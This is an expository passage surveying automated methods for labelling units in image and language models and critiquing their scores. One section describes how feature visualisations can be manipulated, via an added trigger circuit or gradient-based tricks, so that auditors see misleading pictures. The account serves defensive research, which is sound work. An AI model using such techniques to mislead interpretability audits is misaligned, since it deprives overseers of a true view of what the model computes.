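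### Whether a longer formula explains more

The search selects formulas by IoU, and the formulas with up to ten concepts include all the shorter ones, so raising the limit can't lower the best available score. The 68% rise in IoU therefore doesn't show that longer formulas are better descriptions.

The arithmetic also makes it easy for OR to raise the score. Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the mask and their union has U pixels, so the IoU is I/U. Adding a separate concept with i pixels inside the mask and e outside changes the score to (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher whenever i/e is greater than I/U. At the average starting score of 0.059, a concept with 6 pixels inside the mask for every 100 outside raises the score, so the search can add a concept even if about 94% of it lies outside the mask.

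*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposed a second measure, detection accuracy. It is the percentage of pictures containing a label's concept in which the filter's mask overlaps the concept. Formulas of three concepts scored higher than single labels on IoU for nearly every unit in four networks, but they scored higher on detection accuracy for only 43–61% of units, depending on the network. Average detection accuracy generally fell as the formulas grew.

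But detection accuracy is biased in the opposite direction. If no picture contains both A and B, the accuracy of "A OR B" is a weighted average of the accuracies of A and B, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. Even for a filter that detects both cats and cars, the longer label would score no higher than the better single word. The measure also leaves out everything the filter responds to outside the label. Makinwa and colleagues show that IoU overstates the value of long formulas, but their figures don't establish that half of the formulas are worse than single words.

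A more informative measure is how much of the filter's response a label accounts for. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured the share of the mask that falls inside the label's region. In the last layer of ResNet-18, this share was 14% for single labels and 15% for formulas of three concepts, so about 85% of the strongest responses fell outside the label's region in both cases. The average IoU was 0.05 for single labels and 0.08 for formulas. Many of the single labels were scenes, which cover a whole picture, so IoU probably rose mostly because the formulas replaced them with concepts that extend less far beyond the mask.

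Longer formulas distinguish between filters better. In Mu and Andreas's results, "pool table" was the single label of 15 different filters, and only 42% of the single labels belonged to just one filter, while 97% of the three-concept formulas did. Some of these distinctions are surely real, but with 12 billion possible formulas, two filters would rarely get the same one even if they differed only by chance on the probing pictures. Scoring each formula on pictures not used in the search would help separate real distinctions from accidental ones.

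Researchers still have to choose between broad and precise labels when they don't use masks. Bykov and colleagues' method needs only labels for whole pictures, and it scores a formula by how often a picture that fits it activates the unit more than one that doesn't. They describe a trade-off between simplicity and precision. For one ResNet-18 unit, a formula for three kinds of large vehicle scored 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the pictures. When they required a broader formula, the search found one for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which applied to 1.6% and scored 0.82. They also add a significance test because they worry that small IoU scores may be due to chance. The test is useful for rejecting a label proposed in advance, but it is less convincing for a formula found by searching the same pictures, because the best of many candidates will often look significant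 by luck.

### Formulas that are provably the best

Beam search could also cause low scores, because it can discard the beginning of the best formula if that beginning scores poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search guaranteed to find the highest IoU among formulas of up to three concepts. It calculates bounds on the scores that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and drops a partial formula when its upper bound falls below a score that another is sure to reach. On Broden, this search took about 96 minutes per filter, roughly as long as the original beam search, while beam searches with better shortcuts take about two minutes.

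Beam search returned a different formula from the exact search for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The exact search's formulas fit only slightly better. Among the ResNet-18 units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the exact search. Better searching evidently won't make these formulas fit well, so the low scores must come from the vocabulary, the way the method draws the masks, or filters that don't correspond to any short formula.

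Some of the disagreements affect a label's meaning more than its score. Beam search labelled one filter "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes only flowers in dining rooms. The two formulas therefore give different predictions for a new picture of a ball pit in a dining room. The dataset contains no such picture, so both formulas have the same IoU and the annotations can't show which prediction is correct.

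### Responses below the top 0.5%

All the labels so far describe only a filter's strongest responses. La Rosa and colleagues (2023) used a clustering algorithm to divide each filter's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a separate formula for each range. One filter responds to streets in several ranges, and to more specific settings in the higher ones. Another has formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

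They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range of activations. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when looking only at the highest activations. Both figures depend on what the inspector considers related, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a label based on the top 0.5% of activations is often a poor description of moderate ones.

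The lowest range shows that a high IoU does not make a label informative. Its formulas had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. Yet many were uninformative, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same kind of formula appeared in every range of untrained networks. Large regions overlap a lot by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover half of every picture have an expected IoU of about 0.33. La Rosa and colleagues treat these formulas as default labels that the search converges to when there is nothing specific to find. They found default labels in 93% of the lowest ranges in ResNet-18 and in almost none of the top three ranges.

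### Replacing the human annotations

Annotating pictures pixel by pixel is expensive, and a concept that nobody annotated can't appear in a label. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user list any concepts and use a segmentation model to outline them. On a scene classifier, the resulting formulas scored about as well as those from human annotations. In the highest activation range, though, the two methods agreed on only 56% of the labels. Some of the disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others arise because neither vocabulary has a word for the pattern, in which case the user can add one. When La Rosa and Gilpin added shop concepts to the list for one filter, its new formula included them and had a higher IoU.

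Their experiments on a classifier of bird species show why the probing pictures need to suit the network. When they used annotated pictures of ordinary scenes, one of the best-scoring labels was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, eight times Network Dissection's cut-off. The classifier's own pictures contain no pool tables, so the label is useless for understanding how the network tells birds apart. Participants in a 100-person study rated the relevance of the labels from scene pictures at 1.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.3 for labels from bird pictures and a list of bird concepts.

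### Concept induction from background knowledge

*Concept induction* takes its vocabulary from a formal hierarchy of classes and finds labels by logical reasoning. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) use a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia and apply the method to the 64 neurons of a late layer in a scene classifier. Each neuron outputs one number per picture, so the method requires only a list of the objects in each picture, not their positions.

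For each neuron, the positive set P holds the pictures that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative set N those that reach at most 20%. A reasoning program then looks for a class expression E that applies to the positive pictures and not to the negative ones. Since the hierarchy records which classes contain which, the program can propose a general class even where the annotators used narrower words. It ranks the candidates by

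coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|,

where Z₁ is the set of positive pictures to which E applies and Z₂ the set of negative pictures to which it doesn't. This is simply the share of pictures that E sorts correctly. It can be high for a poor label when the negative set is much larger. With 20 positive and 180 negative pictures, an expression that applied to no picture at all would score 0.90.

Dalal and colleagues therefore treat the winning label as a hypothesis and test it on new pictures, which the IoU methods generally don't do. They search Google Images for the label and confirm it if at least 80% of the results activate the neuron. For example, 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (89%) activated the neuron labelled "crosswalk", compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. They confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 neurons. On a further set of pictures, 19 of those 20 neurons responded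 significantly more strongly to pictures for their own label than to the others.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure with a different scene dataset and a different network. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which passed the significance test. The paper compares the 32 neurons with 19 in the earlier work, but the 19 is a count of distinct labels. The comparable figure for the new study is 24, because some neurons share a label, including six labelled "snowy mountain".

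The procedure evidently transfers to a second network, but a neuron with a confirmed label can still respond to many other things. In the final test, the "crosswalk" neuron was active on 95% of the crosswalk pictures and 23% of the others. The "fence" neuron was active on all the fence pictures and 79% of the others. Some of those other pictures may well contain fences, since a search for "city" or "field" doesn't exclude them. But the rule for confirming a label doesn't limit how often the neuron may respond to other things, so almost any label would be confirmed for a neuron that was active on nearly every picture.

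## Describing image units in free text and pictures

Some units respond to a concept in very different visual forms. The best-known examples come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found a unit in CLIP that responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". Other units respond to a real person's face, drawings of that person and their written name. Annotated regions are of little help in describing such a unit, because the regions that activate it don't share a colour, texture or object, and a dataset of everyday scenes is unlikely to have a label for a comic-book hero.

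Newer methods replace the annotations with models that connect pictures and language. Researchers are no longer limited to a fixed list of annotated concepts, but the quality of the labels depends on how well those models work.

### Matching units with words

CLIP can serve as an annotator. One of its networks turns a picture into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training makes the two vectors similar when the text is the picture's caption and dissimilar when it isn't, so CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any picture.

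Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use these estimates to label units in three steps:

1. CLIP scores every picture in an unlabelled set against every word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the researcher records the average of the unit's activation map for each.
3. A matching function compares the unit's activations with each word's scores, and the best-matching word becomes the label.

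The choice of matching function makes a large difference. Their preferred one, SoftWPMI, gives word t the score

Σ log(1 + m(x)(p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t),

where the sum runs over all pictures x. The probability p(t | x) is CLIP's estimate that t, out of all the words in the list, is the right one for x. The weight m(x) expresses how confidently x counts as one of the unit's own pictures. It falls from 0.998 for the picture that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The last term corrects for words that fit everything: p(t) is how well t fits the top pictures of an average unit in the same layer, and λ, here 1, sets the strength of the correction.

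This example uses a made-up unit and four photographs, with weights that differ more than the real ones. Each factor in the table is 1 + m(p − 1).

| Photograph | m | p(bus) | Factor for "bus" | p(street) | Factor for "street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus in a street | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Yellow bus in a street | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Street without a bus | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
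| Beach | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The product of the factors is 0.17 for "bus" and 0.19 for "street", so "street" scores slightly higher. Suppose many units in the layer respond to street scenes, so that p(t) is 0.10 for "street" and 0.02 for "bus". Dividing by these values gives 1.9 for "street" and 8.3 for "bus", and the logarithms are 0.6 and 2.1, so the unit gets the label "bus".

The beach has a weight of 0, so it does not affect the result. The score for "bus" would have been the same if the fourth photograph had shown a bus that failed to activate the unit. SoftWPMI therefore measures whether the unit's top pictures show the concept, but hardly measures whether the unit responds whenever the concept is present.

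Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output units of ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 classes, because the correct label for each of these units is known. With the class names as the word list, SoftWPMI found the correct name for 95% of the units, while plain cosine similarity found it for 16%. They also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a scene classifier, using the same pictures and concepts for both. CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of the output units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used the human annotations. CLIP-Dissect took less than four minutes to label five layers of ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

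Hidden units are harder to label, because training doesn't assign them a named class. Oikarinen and Weng asked online workers whether a label matched a unit's ten top pictures. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words, so the labels are better than chance, but by less than one might expect from the 95%.

In early layers, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. CLIP scores whole pictures, so the method doesn't use where in the picture a unit activates, and it tends to name the object that comes with a pattern. CLIP's own mistakes may also end up in the labels. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* mentions that models trained on pictures and text can classify an apple as an iPod if someone writes "iPod" on it. Labels from a model with that weakness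 could fail to distinguish a unit for music players from a unit for their written name.

A list of 20,000 words might also seem to invite accidental matches. Yan and colleagues derive how much this matters for simpler similarity measures. If the measure is the share of n random pictures on which unit and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen concept's true agreement is at most

2√(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

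below that of the best concept in the list C. For 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.021 with 1,000 words and 0.023 with 20,000. A longer list costs very little. Rare concepts are a bigger problem, because for IoU only pictures where the unit is active or the concept is present count towards n. With 100 such pictures and 20,000 words, the margin is 0.52, which guarantees almost nothing. The result also takes the concept scores as given, so it offers no protection against CLIP's mistakes.

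### Writing captions for image regions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, which describes a unit with a phrase and so can express relations that a single word can't, such as "grass near animals". MILAN takes the 15 pictures that most activate the unit, masks everything except the most active regions, and uses a captioning model to describe what those regions have in common.

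The captioning model learned from people. Its developers collected top regions for about 20,000 units in seven networks, including classifiers and image generators, and asked three people to describe each set. A second model learned how often people use each phrase for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely captions d for the regions E and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

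CLIP-Dissect makes the same kind of correction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.08 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.07 and 0.0001. The scores are −1.8 and −0.8, so the specific phrase scores higher although it is the less likely caption. A larger λ favours rare phrases more, but it also produces ungrammatical ones because it penalises common words such as "the".

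The developers compared MILAN's phrases with human descriptions of units in networks left out of its training data. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For an AlexNet trained on objects, MILAN scored 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the captioning model without the correction and 0.24 for Network Dissection. Results were weaker when the training and test networks differed more. MILAN scored 0.27 on units from classifiers after training only on units from image generators.

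These scores measure agreement with what a person would write about 15 pictures, and the person may be wrong about the unit. The paper treats them as a sanity check. Its examples of failures include "noodle dishes" for a unit that responds to various yellow and green things, and "athletes" for a unit that responds to the crowd behind them. Better captioning has helped only a little so far. *DeViL* (2023) trained a newer captioning model on the same human descriptions, and the average score rose from 0.362 to 0.382.

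A stronger argument for the labels is that they help find units worth changing. The classifier that became more robust without its text neurons was trained on pictures that often had the correct class name written in a corner, and its developers tested it on pictures with random class names. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined as responding to text. Deleting 13 of those raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%, whereas deleting units without regard to their labels raised it by less than one percentage point. The developers used the test pictures to decide how many units to delete; when they did not, the gain was 3.1 points.

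### Weighted sums of concepts

MILAN describes a unit using the 15 pictures that activate it most, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect these pictures account for. They set each filter of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 pictures. On average, a filter's top 15 pictures accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, its top 100 for 1.5%, and its top tenth for 31%. A strongly activating picture matters more than an average one, but there are too few of them to account for most of the filter's effect.

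They therefore describe a unit by a weighted sum that predicts its activation on any picture:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

Each P(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows concept c, taken either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP scores each concept separately, which suits pictures that contain several things at once. A regression on 70% of the pictures finds promising concepts. A search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would improve the prediction too little.

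The formula for one ResNet-50 filter begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a picture has a probability of 0.9 for "ski" and 0.5 for "sled", those two terms add 2.34 + 0.99 = 3.33 to the predicted activation. The filter also responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals, perhaps because of sled dogs. A weighted sum can include dogs with a smaller weight, while a description of the top pictures would cover only the snow.

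For ResNet-50, the predictions of these formulas on pictures held out from the fitting had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. The comparison favours the formulas somewhat, since only they were fitted to the full range of activations. Still, the older labels predict little of a unit's ordinary behaviour, and even the formulas account for only about 14% of the variation.

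A harder test replaces the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how closely the network's loss on each picture matches the original. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always using the unit's average. The formulas scored 0.07, and none of the older methods scored above 0.022. So a list of weighted concepts is still a very poor substitute for the unit, even though it is harder to read than a single word.

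### Testing a guess with new pictures

Testing a unit on a picture of a striped shirt can help show whether it detects zebras or stripes. MAIA, a system from 2024, automates such experiments. It gives a vision-language model, originally GPT-4V, tools that the model can call by writing short Python programs. The model can retrieve the 15 pictures that most activate a unit, generate new pictures from a text prompt, edit pictures, and measure the unit's activation on all of them.

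In a typical run, the model uses the top pictures to list hypotheses, then tests them and revises the list after each experiment. To check "bow tie", for example, it can compare a bow tie on a dog with one on a child, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. When the model is confident, it writes a description and a short label.

MAIA's developers tested it on 100 units in each of three networks. Another language model used each label to write prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and for unrelated pictures. In ResNet-152, the average activation was 3.50 for pictures that matched MAIA's labels and 1.33 for unrelated pictures. For MILAN's labels, the averages were 2.99 and 1.42. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the units with the same tools as MAIA, and the averages for their labels were 4.15 and 1.34. Most of the difference between matching and unrelated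 pictures comes from late layers. In an early part of the network, the averages for MAIA's labels were 0.78 and 0.69, so the labels were almost useless for predicting activation there.

The developers also built 85 artificial units from a program that detects named concepts, so that they knew the correct label for each unit. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to a human expert's in 53%.

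MAIA's image generator sometimes failed to follow instructions, and a failed edit can look like evidence against a correct hypothesis. The developers also warn that MAIA tends to look for confirmation of its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from few pictures, so a person still has to supervise it. Later systems keep MAIA's design but change its components. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a newer model, which can reuse results from earlier experiments in its code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a shorter prompt so that smaller, locally run models can do the task, and tells the model to conclude after 25 rounds.

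Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, replace the open-ended agent with a fixed procedure:

1. Select: keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times its median, which suggests that it responds to something specific. Take its 20 top pictures.
2. Hypothesise: crop the pictures to the active regions, sort the crops into groups that look alike, and let CLIP choose two concepts for each group. A unit with several roles can thus get several labels.
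3. Verify: generate pictures of each concept and compute the activation rate, the share of them that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original pictures do.

One unit in a ResNet-18 shows why the last step is useful. The pictures that activated it most suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

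On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But they discard every hypothesis with a below-average rate and then calculate the average again. With rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, this would raise the average from 0.55 to 0.85 without improving any label. The 73% they got without the verification step is a fairer comparison. On output units, where the correct names are known, their labels were no closer to those names than CLIP-Dissect's. Both had a text similarity of about 0.45 with the best word lists.

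Discarding bad labels still helps anyone who prefers no label to a wrong one. The test is also stricter than the one for concept induction, because a unit that is active on nearly everything can't pass for that reason alone. But it doesn't show what else activates the unit, so a unit for curly textures of any kind would probably pass as "curly dense coat". The test is also limited to concepts the image generator can draw. On a network trained on satellite images, the generated pictures looked quite unlike the real ones, and the activation rate fell to 75%.

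### Pictures made to activate a unit

*Feature visualisation* does without words and without a probing dataset. It starts from a picture of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times. Additional constraints keep the picture from turning into meaningless noise. The result approximates

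x* = arg max f(x), over all possible pictures x,

and a person then has to interpret it. This can reveal a pattern that nobody thought of including in a word list.

An optimised picture often activates a unit far more than any real picture does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. A picture optimised for the model's face area produced about four times the response of a photograph of a face. The paper cautions that the model may not be processing the picture as a face in any ordinary sense.

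Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the picture can be entirely unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Let F be a unit that detects feathers, D a unit that detects doughnuts, and E a detector that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial pictures that occur during visualisation. With a very large constant k, the new unit computes in effect

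A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

The detector E outputs 1 on a photograph, so unit A equals F and responds to feathers. During visualisation, E outputs 0, so A equals D and the resulting picture shows a doughnut. Repeating this circuit shuffled the visualisations of the whole last layer, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, the trigger was the unusually high activations that optimised pictures produce, rather than a detector. All 512 visualisations in one layer came out nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

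An honest developer wouldn't build such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They took the visualisation for an output unit, such as the one for cats, and compared the activations it causes throughout the network with those caused by real photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 the level for photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that the activations for the cat visualisation were about as unlike those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is good evidence that the network processes visualisations of output units differently from photographs in most of its layers. The test provides less evidence about visualisations of early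 filters, which have only a few layers below them.

They also proved that knowing which pictures make a unit respond most and least, and how strongly it responds to each, doesn't determine its response to other pictures. For any such pair of pictures, there are neural networks that fit both and yet differ so much elsewhere that no prediction is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest responses. This is a worst case, and the units that training produces may be more predictable. But the Spider-Man unit shows how the problem can arise in practice. If its optimised picture showed a masked figure in red and blue, a reader couldn't tell from it that the unit also responds to the written word "spider".

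*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts a visualisation from a photograph instead of noise, which keeps the result closer to the pictures the network normally processes. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) presents a way to falsify visualisations without adding anything to the architecture, so an auditor couldn't detect it by looking for extra units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to come up with hypotheses, never to confirm them, and always looking at real pictures as well. They advise against relying on visualisations at all when a regulator audits a model that someone else has trained.

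## Describing neurons in language models

An image filter is active in regions of a picture, whereas a neuron in a language model is active on tokens. The neuron's activation on a token also depends on the text before it, so the same neuron may be active on "bank" after a mention of loans but not after a mention of a river. To describe a neuron, researchers therefore collect excerpts of text and mark the tokens on which it is most active.

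Neurons in language models can respond to word fragments, grammar, topics or page layout, and nobody has annotated a large body of text for all of these, as Broden does for visual concepts in images. Most methods instead have a second language model read excerpts that activate a neuron and write a description of it.

Unlike those of most image filters, the activations can also be negative, because Llama 3.1 8B and many other current models have gated neurons, which compute

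a = SiLU(w₁ · h) × (w₂ · h).

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. With w₁ · h = 4 and w₂ · h = −2, the gate is open and the activation is 3.93 × (−2) = −7.9. With w₁ · h = −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is 0.14.

A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output weights v from the token's vector instead of adding them, so each sign needs its own description. Sometimes the two descriptions are related. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a Llama neuron that activates most positively on texts that mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra, and most negatively on texts about Portland and Puget Sound. For another neuron, Arora and colleagues list words such as "we" and "them" on the positive side and "I"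 on the negative side.

### The explain, simulate and score loop

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure. For each neuron, it has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
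2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation of every token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the neuron's score.

In the third step, GPT-4 simulates the neuron. Its prediction for a token is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each number. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, the prediction is 6.0.

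The following made-up example compares two descriptions of one neuron on eight tokens.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "legal terms" | Predicted from "rental contracts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tenant | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| signed | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lease | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| after | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hearing | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The correlation between the real activations a and the predictions s is

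r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²),

where ā and s̄ are the averages. For "legal terms", the averages are 2 and 3, and the score is 58/√(88 × 90) = 0.65. For "rental contracts", it is 76/√(88 × 72) = 0.95. Halving every prediction would leave both scores the same, because correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the activations and ignores their overall level.

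The two scores differ because of "hearing", where the broader description predicts an activation that doesn't occur. If the excerpt had ended one token earlier, "legal terms" would have scored 0.97 and "rental contracts" 0.95. Which description scores higher can therefore depend on the choice of text, and EleutherAI, a research group, warns that this kind of score favours broad descriptions. Bills and colleagues reported scores on a mixture of top excerpts and random ones, because most neurons are active too rarely for a random sample alone to be informative.

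They also devised a more direct test, which they call ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's predictions of the next token change. The score is

1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average).

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than the average scores 0. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with high scores, because a description might help GPT-4 predict the activations in a way that a human reader couldn't follow.

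### Results for GPT-2 XL

The vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, with an average score of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI reported that slightly more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the top 0.6% of descriptions, by GPT-4's own assessment, were far from faithful.

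A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator used a good description badly, or that no short description fits the neuron. Bills and colleagues found some evidence on each. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores rose slowly as explainers got larger, and that larger simulators were also better but still worse than people. Scores fell sharply when the model under study was larger.

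To see how much the neurons themselves accounted for the low scores, Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain. They described a random direction, simulated it from the description, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some directions in that layer fairly well. However, because the search had adjusted the directions to fit their descriptions, the score doesn't show that the model being explained uses them.

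OpenAI also pointed out that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

### Training the explainer and the simulator

Choi and colleagues kept the loop but improved most of its parts. They applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. They got better descriptions by putting brackets around the tokens that activated a neuron most, instead of listing the neuron's activation after every token. They generated many descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score.

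One neuron in the last layer shows why it helps to try several descriptions. Of five descriptions of its positive activations, one about technical information scored 0.01, one about the capital letters "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one about word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The explainer was given excerpts in English, Russian and Italian, and most of its descriptions missed the letters the excerpts had in common.

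Scoring so many descriptions with a large simulator would have taken too much compute, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict all the activations in an excerpt at once. They then produced 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the highest-scoring ones. With 50 attempts per neuron, the trained explainer did as well as the untrained one would with about 150. The final database contains the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron's positive activations and the best of 25 for its negative activations.

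Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, a member of their team, on 100 neurons. The expert saw the same kind of excerpts, could check a description's score and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. On new text, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The trained simulator might have given the automatic descriptions higher scores because it had learned from similar ones, so the team repeated the comparison with a larger, untrained simulator. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34.

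The second comparison is good evidence that the automatic descriptions were at least as good as the expert's by this measure. But scores depend heavily on the simulator, as the same descriptions scored 0.61 with one and 0.38 with another. The rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 therefore overstates the progress, especially since the text and the model studied also differed.

The savings are easier to interpret. The database cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 in total. At 3.6 minutes per description, one person would have needed about 55,000 hours to describe both signs of every neuron.

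Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top excerpts and five random ones for each activation sign, so the scores are little evidence of how well the descriptions fit moderate activations. They found "bible" neurons that were also active on text unrelated to the Bible. A user who searches the database for neurons about religion would find these neurons, but would be wrong to infer that the model is representing religion whenever they are active.

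### Several descriptions for one neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for polysemantic neurons that always writes five descriptions per neuron. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of a neuron's activations and uses another model to turn them into vectors, with similar texts getting similar vectors. It then clusters the excerpts into five groups, and a language model describes what the top 20 excerpts in each group have in common.

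PRISM tested a description by generating texts that fit it and comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on ordinary text. Its main measure, the AUC, is the share of all pairs of one matching and one ordinary text in which the matching text activates the neuron more. If three matching texts produce activations of 5, 3 and 1, and three ordinary texts produce 2, 0 and 0, the matching text has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A description that doesn't help predict the neuron's activations would score about 0.5.

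On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged an AUC of 0.85, while the single descriptions from 2023 averaged 0.64. But picking the best of five raises the score by itself. When the developers gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five averaged 0.65. We should therefore attribute only the increase from 0.65 to 0.85 to PRISM, which is still substantial.

PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.65 on average on GPT-2 XL and 0.52 on Llama 3.1 8B, where the best of the five reached 0.71. A typical PRISM description is about as good as one from 2023 on GPT-2 XL and almost uninformative on Llama 3.1 8B. If a neuron had five roles and PRISM had found them all, each description should have scored well.

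Five descriptions can still show that a neuron is less simple than it seemed. OpenAI had marked one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an". If a neuron has only one role, its five descriptions should be nearly the same, as they were for a neuron that responds to units of time.

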